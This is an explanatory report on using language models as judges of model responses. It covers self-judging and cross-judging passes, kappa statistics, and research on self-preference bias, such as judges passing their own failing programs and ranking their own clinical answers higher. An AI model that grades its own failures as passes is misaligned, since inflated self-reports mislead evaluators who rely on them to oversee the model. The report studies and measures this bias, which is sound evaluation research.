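# Judging model responses in several passes: self-judging, cross-judging and the handling of disputed and ambiguous cases

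## What is a judge model, and what happens in each judging pass?

A judge model is a language model that grades language model responses. Developers and researchers use judge models to evaluate chatbots, coding assistants and similar systems when nobody has time to read every response. The model being tested is called the candidate model, and the judge's grade for a response is called a verdict, which in this report is usually pass or fail. In self-judging, the judge and the candidate are the same model. A model may grade its own responses too generously, a bias called self-preference, so a common design adds cross-judging, in which a different model grades the same responses. A final step settles the cases where the two verdicts differ.

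### Why models grade free text

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the key, but this works poorly for free text. If the key is "Henry VIII" and the response is a full sentence about Henry the Eighth, an exact-match test marks a correct answer wrong. Looser programs count the words that a response shares with a reference answer, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered such measures ineffective for open-ended questions. Exact matching does badly even on trivia answers, where human graders hardly ever disagree. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that its agreement with human graders was 26 percentage points lower than the humans' agreement with one another. Evaluators could turn every question into multiple choice, but the test would be narrower and less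 like ordinary use. Human graders handle free text well, but they are slow and expensive.

Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model) and made the first systematic study of the practice, which they and others had already tried informally. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Adoption took a while. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published up to 2024 and found that 17.1% used a judge model. By July 2026, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) described model judging as the dominant way to evaluate many text-generation tasks.

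### Three grading formats

The judge can compare two responses to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. This suits rankings, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the responses can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent result 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. To correct for this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same response won twice.

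A judge can also read one response at a time and give it a numerical score, instead of comparing pairs. Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to miss small differences in quality and to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Someone also has to choose a cut-off score to decide which responses count as failures.

With a rubric, the evaluator breaks the task into separate requirements and the judge marks each one pass or fail. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests models on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, uses this format. On 200 rubric items that two people also graded, the judge agreed with one person on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%, while the two people agreed with each other on 94.5%. Some rubrics allow more than two verdicts per item. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, allows three, but its final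 scoring counts only "satisfied" as covered, so borderline items are all scored as not covered.

A reference answer helps in any of these formats. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With their default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step first, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution.

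### From saved responses to a final count

Before any judging, the candidate model answers every question and the evaluator saves the responses. A language model usually words its answer differently on each run, so if a second judge graded fresh responses, nobody could tell whether a changed verdict came from the judge or from the response.

In the self-judging pass, a model judges its own response in a new session, with no record of having written it. The evaluator supplies the question, the saved response, the grading criteria and a reference answer if there is one, but leaves out the name of the model that wrote the response. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of blinding among the ways to reduce a judge's bias toward related models. The evaluator should also remove any label that reveals the experimental condition, as *Optimizing Visibility in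 Generative Engines* (2026) recommends in a survey of methods for making web content more visible in AI-generated answers. Blinding is only partial, since the response keeps its style.

In the cross-judging pass, a different model judges the same saved responses using the same prompt, word for word. The second judge must not see the first verdict, or the agreement between the two would partly measure deference. The prompt has to stay fixed because its wording can change verdicts. Thakur and colleagues tried four grading prompts of increasing length and detail. As the prompts grew, the three best judges' agreement with human verdicts held steady or improved slightly, while the weaker judges' agreement fell.

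Judge models can apply different standards even when they are given the same prompt. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models handle long patient records, used one judging prompt with two Anthropic models. On the method behind the paper's main finding, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 25.3% of the responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 32.5%.

Next the evaluator sorts the responses into three groups: agreed, where the two verdicts match; disputed, where they differ; and invalid, where at least one verdict is missing, refused or unreadable. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models comply with research-integrity norms, used two judges on 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned 21,492 valid verdicts and Claude Opus 4.7 returned 20,621, which left 20,548 responses with two valid verdicts. The judges agreed on 96.3% of those and disagreed on roughly 760,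 fewer than the 1,052 responses with at least one invalid verdict.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe models' factual errors are, found that judges don't fail at random, so dropping invalid judgments can skew the results. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the second judge's calls failed so often that only 95 of 4,000 responses had scores from both judges. Agreement on those 95 is poor evidence about the other 3,905.

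The disputed cases go to a resolver, which may be a person, a model or a rule. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early reading, used three judges and a majority vote. In English, all three agreed on 92.1% of the short answers, and the vote settled the rest. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) used a fourth model instead. Three judges independently labelled 249 failed runs by coding agents by type of failure, without being told which model had produced each run. They assigned identical sets of labels to 104 runs. The other 145 went to the fourth model, along with the original material and the three judges' labels and reasons under anonymous identifiers. Its instructions ruled out majority voting. A resolver with that much information can weigh the arguments on each side, but its decision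 is not independent of the earlier passes.

| Step | What the grader receives | What the evaluator hides |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judging | Question, saved response, criteria, any reference answer | Author's name, experimental condition |
| Cross-judging | The same material in the same prompt | Author's name, experimental condition, the self-judge's verdict and reasons |
| Resolution | The same material and, in some designs, the earlier verdicts and reasons | Author's name, and which judge gave which verdict |

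For the final count the evaluator adds the resolver's decisions to the agreed verdicts and reports the invalid cases separately.

### A running example

In this invented example, a candidate model answers 1,000 questions and grades its own responses. A second model then grades the same responses, and every verdict from both models is valid.

| | Cross-judge passes | Cross-judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
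| Self-judge passes | 730 | 90 | 820 |
| Self-judge fails | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The self-judge marks 18% of the responses as failures and the cross-judge marks 24%. Their verdicts match on 880 responses and differ on 120. If the evaluator keeps the matching verdicts, the final failure rate can be anywhere from 15% to 27%, depending on how many of the 120 disputed responses the resolver marks as failures.

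Among the disputed responses, the cross-judge alone fails 90 and the self-judge alone fails 30. The self-judge may be too lenient on its own work, or the cross-judge may be too strict. We can't tell which from the table, because it records only the judges' decisions and not which responses were actually bad.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

To find out how good a judge is, the evaluator needs reference labels, that is, verdicts to treat as correct, which may come from a program, an expert or a panel. Two rates then describe the judge:

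- The detection rate is the share of truly failing responses that the judge fails.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of truly passing responses that the judge fails.

If 50 of a separate set of 200 responses truly fail, a judge that marks 40 of those 50 and 6 of the 150 good ones as failures has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. It reports 46 failures, or 23%, which is close to the true 25%, but 16 of its verdicts are wrong. The 10 missed failures and 6 false alarms partly cancel in the total, so a believable failure rate is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

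Overall accuracy can also mislead. If only 5% of responses fail, a judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the failures. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google's guidance on auditing judges includes a similar warning that a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the items are good. Most evaluators can't detect this problem. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on measuring models' uncertainty and found that 61 used some kind of automated grading, but only 14 of those had checked the grader against human verdicts.

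The meaning of "false positive" varies between the original papers because they count different verdicts as positive. In *Judging the Judges* and *BLUEX v2*, the positive verdict is "correct", so a false positive is a bad response that the judge passed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, counts a violation as positive, so a false positive is good behaviour that the judge flagged. "Sensitivity" and "specificity" swap meanings in the same way. Ilia and Aziz take "correct" as positive, so their specificity corresponds to what this report calls the detection rate.

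### Cohen's kappa

Two judges can be compared without reference labels. The obvious measure is raw agreement, 0.88 in the running example, but two judges who pass most responses will agree often even if they pick their failures at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

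*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of judge models with human graders, spells out the calculation of $P_e$: for each possible verdict, multiply the two judges' rates of giving it, then add up the products. In the example the self-judge fails 18% of responses and the cross-judge 24%, so by chance they would both fail $0.18 \times 0.24 = 0.0432$ of them and both pass $0.82 \times 0.76 = 0.6232$. The sum is 0.666. Kappa is therefore

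$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.666}{1 - 0.666} \approx 0.64.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two judges have a kappa of 0.64. *BLUEX v2* follows a convention that calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but substantial agreement may still not be good enough for a particular purpose.

The correction for chance can be large. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models adapt to context, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of cases, more than in the running example. Their kappa was only 0.453, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points above kappa for each judge. A judge with 85% agreement in that study has a kappa of about 0.48.

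Kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. For one of the methods in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, each judge passed only one of 83 responses (1.2%), and kappa was −0.012. That value is consistent with the judges passing different responses and agreeing on the other 81, so it is poor evidence that they did worse than guessing. Thakur and colleagues replaced Cohen's kappa with Scott's pi on theoretical grounds. Scott's pi calculates chance agreement from the two judges' average rates. The choice hardly matters for the running example, where both measures round to 0.64.

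Neither statistic shows which judge is stricter. Both values would be the same if the self-judge had been the stricter one, with 90 failures to the cross-judge's 30.

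## Do models grade their own answers too generously?

The running example left open whether the self-judge was too lenient or the cross-judge too strict. Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways of measuring self-preference directly. Many models favour their own answers, some don't, and a few mark themselves down. The size of the effect is disputed. A 2026 re-analysis of four earlier studies removed about 90% of the measured effect.

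### Why a high win rate proves nothing

The obvious test is to count how often a judge picks its own answers over another model's, but a high count doesn't prove bias, because the judge's answers may really be better. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's 95% of the time might be right in every case.

The model that gives itself the higher win rate can still be the less biased judge. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) paired Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (72B means 72 billion parameters) with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and had each judge the same pairs of answers to open-ended instructions. Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave itself 50.0%, but a panel of three other models gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%. If the panel is right, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points.

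Measuring bias therefore takes reference labels for which answer ought to win. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define a judge's bias as the share of comparisons in which it votes for its own answer, minus the share in which its own answer really is better. The difference splits into two kinds of error:

$$\text{bias} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{unearned credit} - \text{accuracy} \times \text{unrecognised merit}$$

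Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Unearned credit is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognised merit is how often it votes against its own answer when that answer is better.

Take a judge whose answers deserve to win 70% of the time. It votes for them 40% of the time when they are worse and 90% of the time when they are better. Its bias is

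$$0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.12 - 0.07 = 0.05.$$

It votes for itself in 75% of comparisons and should do so in 70%.

The two errors partly cancel, just as missed failures and false alarms do in a failure rate. If this judge recognised its better answers only 83% of the time, its bias would be almost zero, but it would still award itself 40% of the comparisons it ought to lose. Several studies therefore look at unearned credit separately. In pass-or-fail grading, the equivalent is the share of its own failures that a judge passes, or one minus the detection rate.

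### Tasks with checkable answers

Reference labels are most trustworthy when a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used MATH500 (500 maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming tasks). Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each comparison was run in both orders and counted as a tie if the judge picked different winners. To check whether judges' votes for their own answers were justified, the researchers looked at the comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

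In those comparisons, strong judges were mostly right when they picked their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. The models that did best on a task also tended to judge it most accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also picked their own answers more often, as fair judges with better answers would.

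When its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, against 55% and 52% over all comparisons. Stronger models chose their own wrong answers more often than weaker ones did, clearly on maths and factual questions and less clearly on code.

The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong in these comparisons. Suppose it is right in 96 out of 100 and votes for itself in all 96. If it also votes for itself in 86% of the other four, it gains only three or four undeserved wins.

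The 86% may not reflect favouritism. The judge has just failed to solve these problems, so it may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues did not test how the judge would treat another model's wrong answer, which matters because that comparison would help distinguish favouritism from inability.

### When there is no answer key

For open-ended text, *Beyond the Surface* relies on the panel of three models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The bias score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it. To check the panel, the researchers had people compare answers to 100 of the instructions. The people agreed with the panel on 74% of the comparisons. Some of the disagreements cancelled out, so the overall win rates from the people and the panel were within 1.5 to 3 points of each other. A measured bias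 of two or three points could therefore be an error in the panel.

Some biases were far larger. When each model judged its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by only 2.1. The researchers concluded that larger models judge themselves more fairly and recommended using them as judges.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used numerical scores instead of comparisons, and human ratings instead of a panel of models. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. The same nine models then scored all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and three trained human raters scored them as well. A regression then predicted each judge's score from the human score. Leaving out a few terms, it has the form

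$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own},$$

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The constant $\delta$ absorbs the judge's general leniency, $\beta$ measures how closely it follows the human ratings, and $\gamma$ is its self-preference. Suppose $\delta$ is 0, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, and two answers both have a human score of 0.5. The judge would give another model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65.

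GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. In the full regression, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers by related models.

The human ratings are the weak point. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, where raters can easily agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, averaged only 0.28. If the ratings miss part of the real difference in quality, that part can show up in the regression as an effect of authorship. Strong models would then seem to overrate their own answers and weak models to underrate theirs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker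 model, does not, so noisy ratings probably don't explain everything.

### Pass-or-fail grading

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures the effect in rubric grading, the format closest to the running example. For each judge, the paper divides the share of failures it wrongly passes in its own answers by the share it wrongly passes in unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both.

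Pombal and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as one of their benchmarks. Each of 5,685 hidden tests served as a criterion, and the judge had to predict whether the program would pass it. The table shows seven of the twelve judges they tested.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Accuracy over all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
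| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failure of its own as one by an unrelated model, yet it was also the most accurate of the twelve judges. Both are possible because its programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests. It wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which would raise its reported pass rate by about 2.3 percentage points. That hardly matters when the next model is ten points behind, but it could reverse the order of two models a point apart.

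The ratio is also a poor guide to how many failures a judge lets through. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both passed 38% of their own failing programs, but GPT-5's ratio is much higher because it almost never passed other models' failing programs. Llama 4 Maverick passed more than three quarters of its own failing programs but has a ratio of only 1.3, because it was nearly as lenient with other models.

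On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", the ratios were much closer to 1, ranging from 0.98 to 1.47. Only two of the twelve were reliably above 1. GPT-5's ratio was the highest, but it is based on 32 failures, 7 of them wrongly passed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has criteria that people wrote and no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. The ratios ran from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which was harder on itself than on others, to 1.54 for GPT-5. They also calculated how far each judge shifted the models' final scores, after subtracting its average leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, raised its own by almost 11, the largest change any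 judge made to its own score, while the larger Gemma 3 12B lowered its own by about 2.

Gemma 3 4B was one of the least accurate judges on HealthBench, but its inaccuracy does not fully explain which models it overrated. A judge that can barely tell good answers from bad will overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, and Gemma 3 4B did lower the score of GPT-5, the best performer, by 12.5 points. However, it raised the scores of the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, and those of the Llama models, which had the lowest reference scores, by less than 2.

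Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats on IFEval, using the nine judges with downloadable weights. Choosing between two answers produced clearly more self-preference than giving pass-or-fail verdicts or a single overall score, which produced about the same amount as each other. One possible reason is that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer beside it. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once. This evidence favours pass-or-fail grading over comparisons for the self-judging pass, though it comes from a single benchmark. A majority vote of several judges generally reduced the bias further but didn't eliminate it.

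### One answer, eight judges

Another way to rule out differences in quality is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clinical questions that practising US doctors had asked an online service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, presented in random order and without names, from best to worst. The main measure is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

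All eight judges favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), where the largest possible difference in a list of eight is seven positions. The average ranks in the table are calculated from the rank differences and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report, and the last column compares scores on a scale of 0 to 5.

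| Judge | Its answers' average rank from the other judges | Average rank it gave its own answers | Difference in rank | Extra score it gave its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
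| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

A judge's scores and ranks can give opposite results on whether it favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above nearly all their rivals. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones. Ranks remove the effect of this strictness, which raw scores mix with self-preference.

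A plain win rate would also be misleading here, because it doesn't show whether a model ranks its own answers higher than other judges do. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of their rivals, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

Hiding the names did little to prevent self-preference. When the researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer labelled with its author, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference, with an effect of 1.26 positions on a random 100 questions. The effect was smaller in 200 simulated patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

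The experiment has no reference labels because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. The other seven judges' average rank is only their collective opinion, and a model that ranks its own answer differently could be right. The result shows that models systematically rank their own answers higher than other models do, but not that these higher ranks are wrong.

### Would the judge favour any wrong answer?

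Roytburg and colleagues tested the objection that hangs over the 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B. Their control has three steps:

1. Find a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question are also worse than that same reference answer.
3. Put one of those in place of the judge's answer, ask the judge to compare again, and subtract the new probability from the old one. If several models qualify, use their average.

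Self-preference is only the difference between the scores a judge gives its own wrong answers and those it gives other models' wrong answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54.1%. This figure is lower than 86% partly because it averages probabilities instead of counting final verdicts. The difference was 20.0 points, so the judge would have given other models' wrong answers about 34%. Most of the apparent favouritism was the judge failing to recognise wrong answers to problems it couldn't solve.

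The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies: the two by Chen and colleagues, one of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues, and one of reading-comprehension answers by Mahbub and Feng. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the findings stayed statistically significant. The effect reversed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on news summaries, where they were 18 to 23 points more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own.

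The 89.6% average gives equal weight to each combination of judge and task, and it counts a combination whose effect turned negative as a reduction of more than 100%. The reduction was smaller for many of the judges that favoured themselves. For Qwen2.5-72B, the control removed 60% to 69% of the effect on the three checkable tasks. The effect fell from 43.5 to 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B on open-ended instructions, and from 65.4 to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. In the paper, the 89.6% is an average reduction in the size of the effect, although the conference's plain-language summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes it as a share of reported instances.

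The control also overturns the finding that larger models judge themselves more fairly. Roytburg and colleagues used the answers and labels that accompany *Beyond the Surface*. Their results for the Qwen2.5 models on open-ended instructions were as follows.

| Judge | Vote for its own answer when it is worse | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
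| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model was in effect choosing at random. A judge that chooses at random gives itself half the wins, so if its answers should almost never win, its bias score is close to 50 points. This probably explains most of the 41.7 points in *Beyond the Surface*. After the correction, only the larger judges show self-preference.

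The other model's answer may not be "equally wrong". The control guarantees only that both answers lost to the same reference answer, so one could still be much worse than the other, especially on open-ended tasks, where the labels come from models. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and again using only models of similar overall ability. Both gave consistent results with wider margins of error. Some of the samples are very small, though. The 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 come from just 20 wrong answers.

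The control is meant to show why a judge votes for its own bad answers, but for some purposes the reason doesn't matter. In a self-judging pass, the judge grades only its own answers, and its failures are concentrated on questions it finds hard. If it passes those failures, the score is inflated by the same amount whether the cause is favouritism or incompetence. The uncorrected rate therefore better indicates how many failures self-judging will miss, while the corrected rate better predicts whether a different judge of similar ability would do better. If the excess is close to zero, replacing the self-judge with an equally weak judge will change little.

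### Which results the control reaches

Roytburg and colleagues did not re-run the other studies, and the newest judge they tested, Llama 4 Scout, dates from April 2025. How far their criticism applies to each study depends on that study's design.

*Play Favorites* could well count some leniency as self-preference, because its regression adjusts for a judge's general leniency but not for whether the judge could have answered the prompt itself. This would happen if judges are more lenient on prompts they can't answer.

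GPT-5's 20-fold ratio compares how often it passes its own failures with how often it passes other models' failures. But the other models also fail tests that GPT-5 finds easy, and it can easily spot those failures. Pombal and colleagues made the comparison fairer by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. On the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude's, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 12.8. With Qwen3-235B as the other model, the ratio was 12.3. On HealthBench, the same check gave ratios of 1.4 to 1.5 for these two comparisons.

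These figures are good evidence that GPT-5 treats its own failures differently, but not that it does so because it wrote them. One program can fail a test by crashing and another through a subtle error, and across the twelve models, better coders produced failures that were harder for judges to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore also grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they compared. It was zero in the group that was easiest to judge, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

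The control can't be applied to the clinical rankings, because nobody has established which of those answers are wrong. Weak judging can still distort them. An erratic judge pushes every answer towards the middle of its ranking, so if its own answers are poor, it will seem to favour them. That could explain the small effect for Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5, on the other hand, might rank its own answers first more often than the other judges do because it is better at recognising the best answer. Neither explanation works for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at 4.7. That is close to the midpoint of 4.5, where more accurate or more erratic judging would hardly move them. Either GPT-5.6 Sol favours its own answers or it has a very different idea of what makes a good one, and we can't tell which from the rankings.

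### Do more capable models favour themselves less?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of wrong answers by comparing answers of equal quality. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair. To remove the effects of position and general taste in style, they subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs without the judge's own answers.

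They also required each judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of a set of pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more, to exclude judges that seem fair only because they guess. Among the models they analysed, greater capability was often unrelated to self-preference and sometimes went with more of it. Several of the best models could tell good answers from bad ones but still clearly favoured their own.

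The scores are too noisy to support such a strict definition of "equal". When the two benchmark judges scored the same answer, they differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the permitted gap. Averaging their scores helps, but some pairs counted as equal must still differ in quality. If a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer get the same score, the strong model's is more likely to be better. A strong judge could then look biased for choosing correctly. The researchers did check their method on 1,000 answers they had chosen to be hard to separate. Three experts grouped the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

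The decomposition shows how bias can shrink as models grow, as *Beyond the Surface* found, even though stronger models vote for their own wrong answers more often, as Chen and colleagues found. Suppose a weak model's answers should win 20% of comparisons and it votes for itself in half of the rest. These undeserved votes add $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ to its bias. For a strong model whose answers should win 90% of comparisons, and which votes for itself in 80% of the rest, they add only $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The strong model makes far fewer errors in its own favour because it has far fewer wrong answers to vote for.

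The corrected figures for the Qwen2.5 models agree in direction with those of Yang and colleagues, so a more capable model can still favor its own answers. But self-preference doesn't reliably increase with capability. In the clinical rankings, the two GPT-5.6 models showed by far the largest effects, although Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers. A developer who uses a stronger model for self-judging can expect a smaller total error, but can't assume the model will catch a larger share of its own failures.

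## Why does self-preference arise, and can the same model correct it?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for self-preference. A judge may recognise its own writing and favour it. It may favour any text it finds predictable, which its own text usually is. It may repeat the mistake it made when it answered the question. Or its verdict may change when it is told who wrote the text. More than one of these can be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, disguising the text might stop a judge from recognising it, but won't help a judge that repeats its own mistake.

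### Recognising its own text

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, explains that a judge with no record of what it wrote can only notice regularities in the text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The better a trained version was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

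This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged. A model might decide which summary is better and then guess that the better one is its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer picked the one they considered best. The preference itself is also in doubt, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer showed it on news summaries once Roytburg and colleagues applied their control.

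Self-recognition is harder when the judge sees only one text, as in pass-or-fail grading. Of Panickssery's three models, only GPT-4 had more than trivial accuracy in that format, and it rarely labeled any summary as its own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the paper's 90% baseline, which is the accuracy a model would get by always answering "no" if each of the ten had written a tenth of the texts. When the models had to name the author, they did little better than chance.

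Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by disguising the judge's own answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each choice. Judges then compared pairs of answers, and the study focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judges less likely to recognize it as their own and less likely to prefer it. Human raters saw no difference in quality, and the same changes affected the judges much less when neither answer was theirs.

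In a follow-up with four more judges, the synonyms raised the judges' accuracy on these comparisons by 3 to 7 percentage points. Mistral Small gained the most, from 26.8% to 33.5%, but recognition can hardly explain that gain, because the model had recognised its own answers only 8% of the time to begin with.

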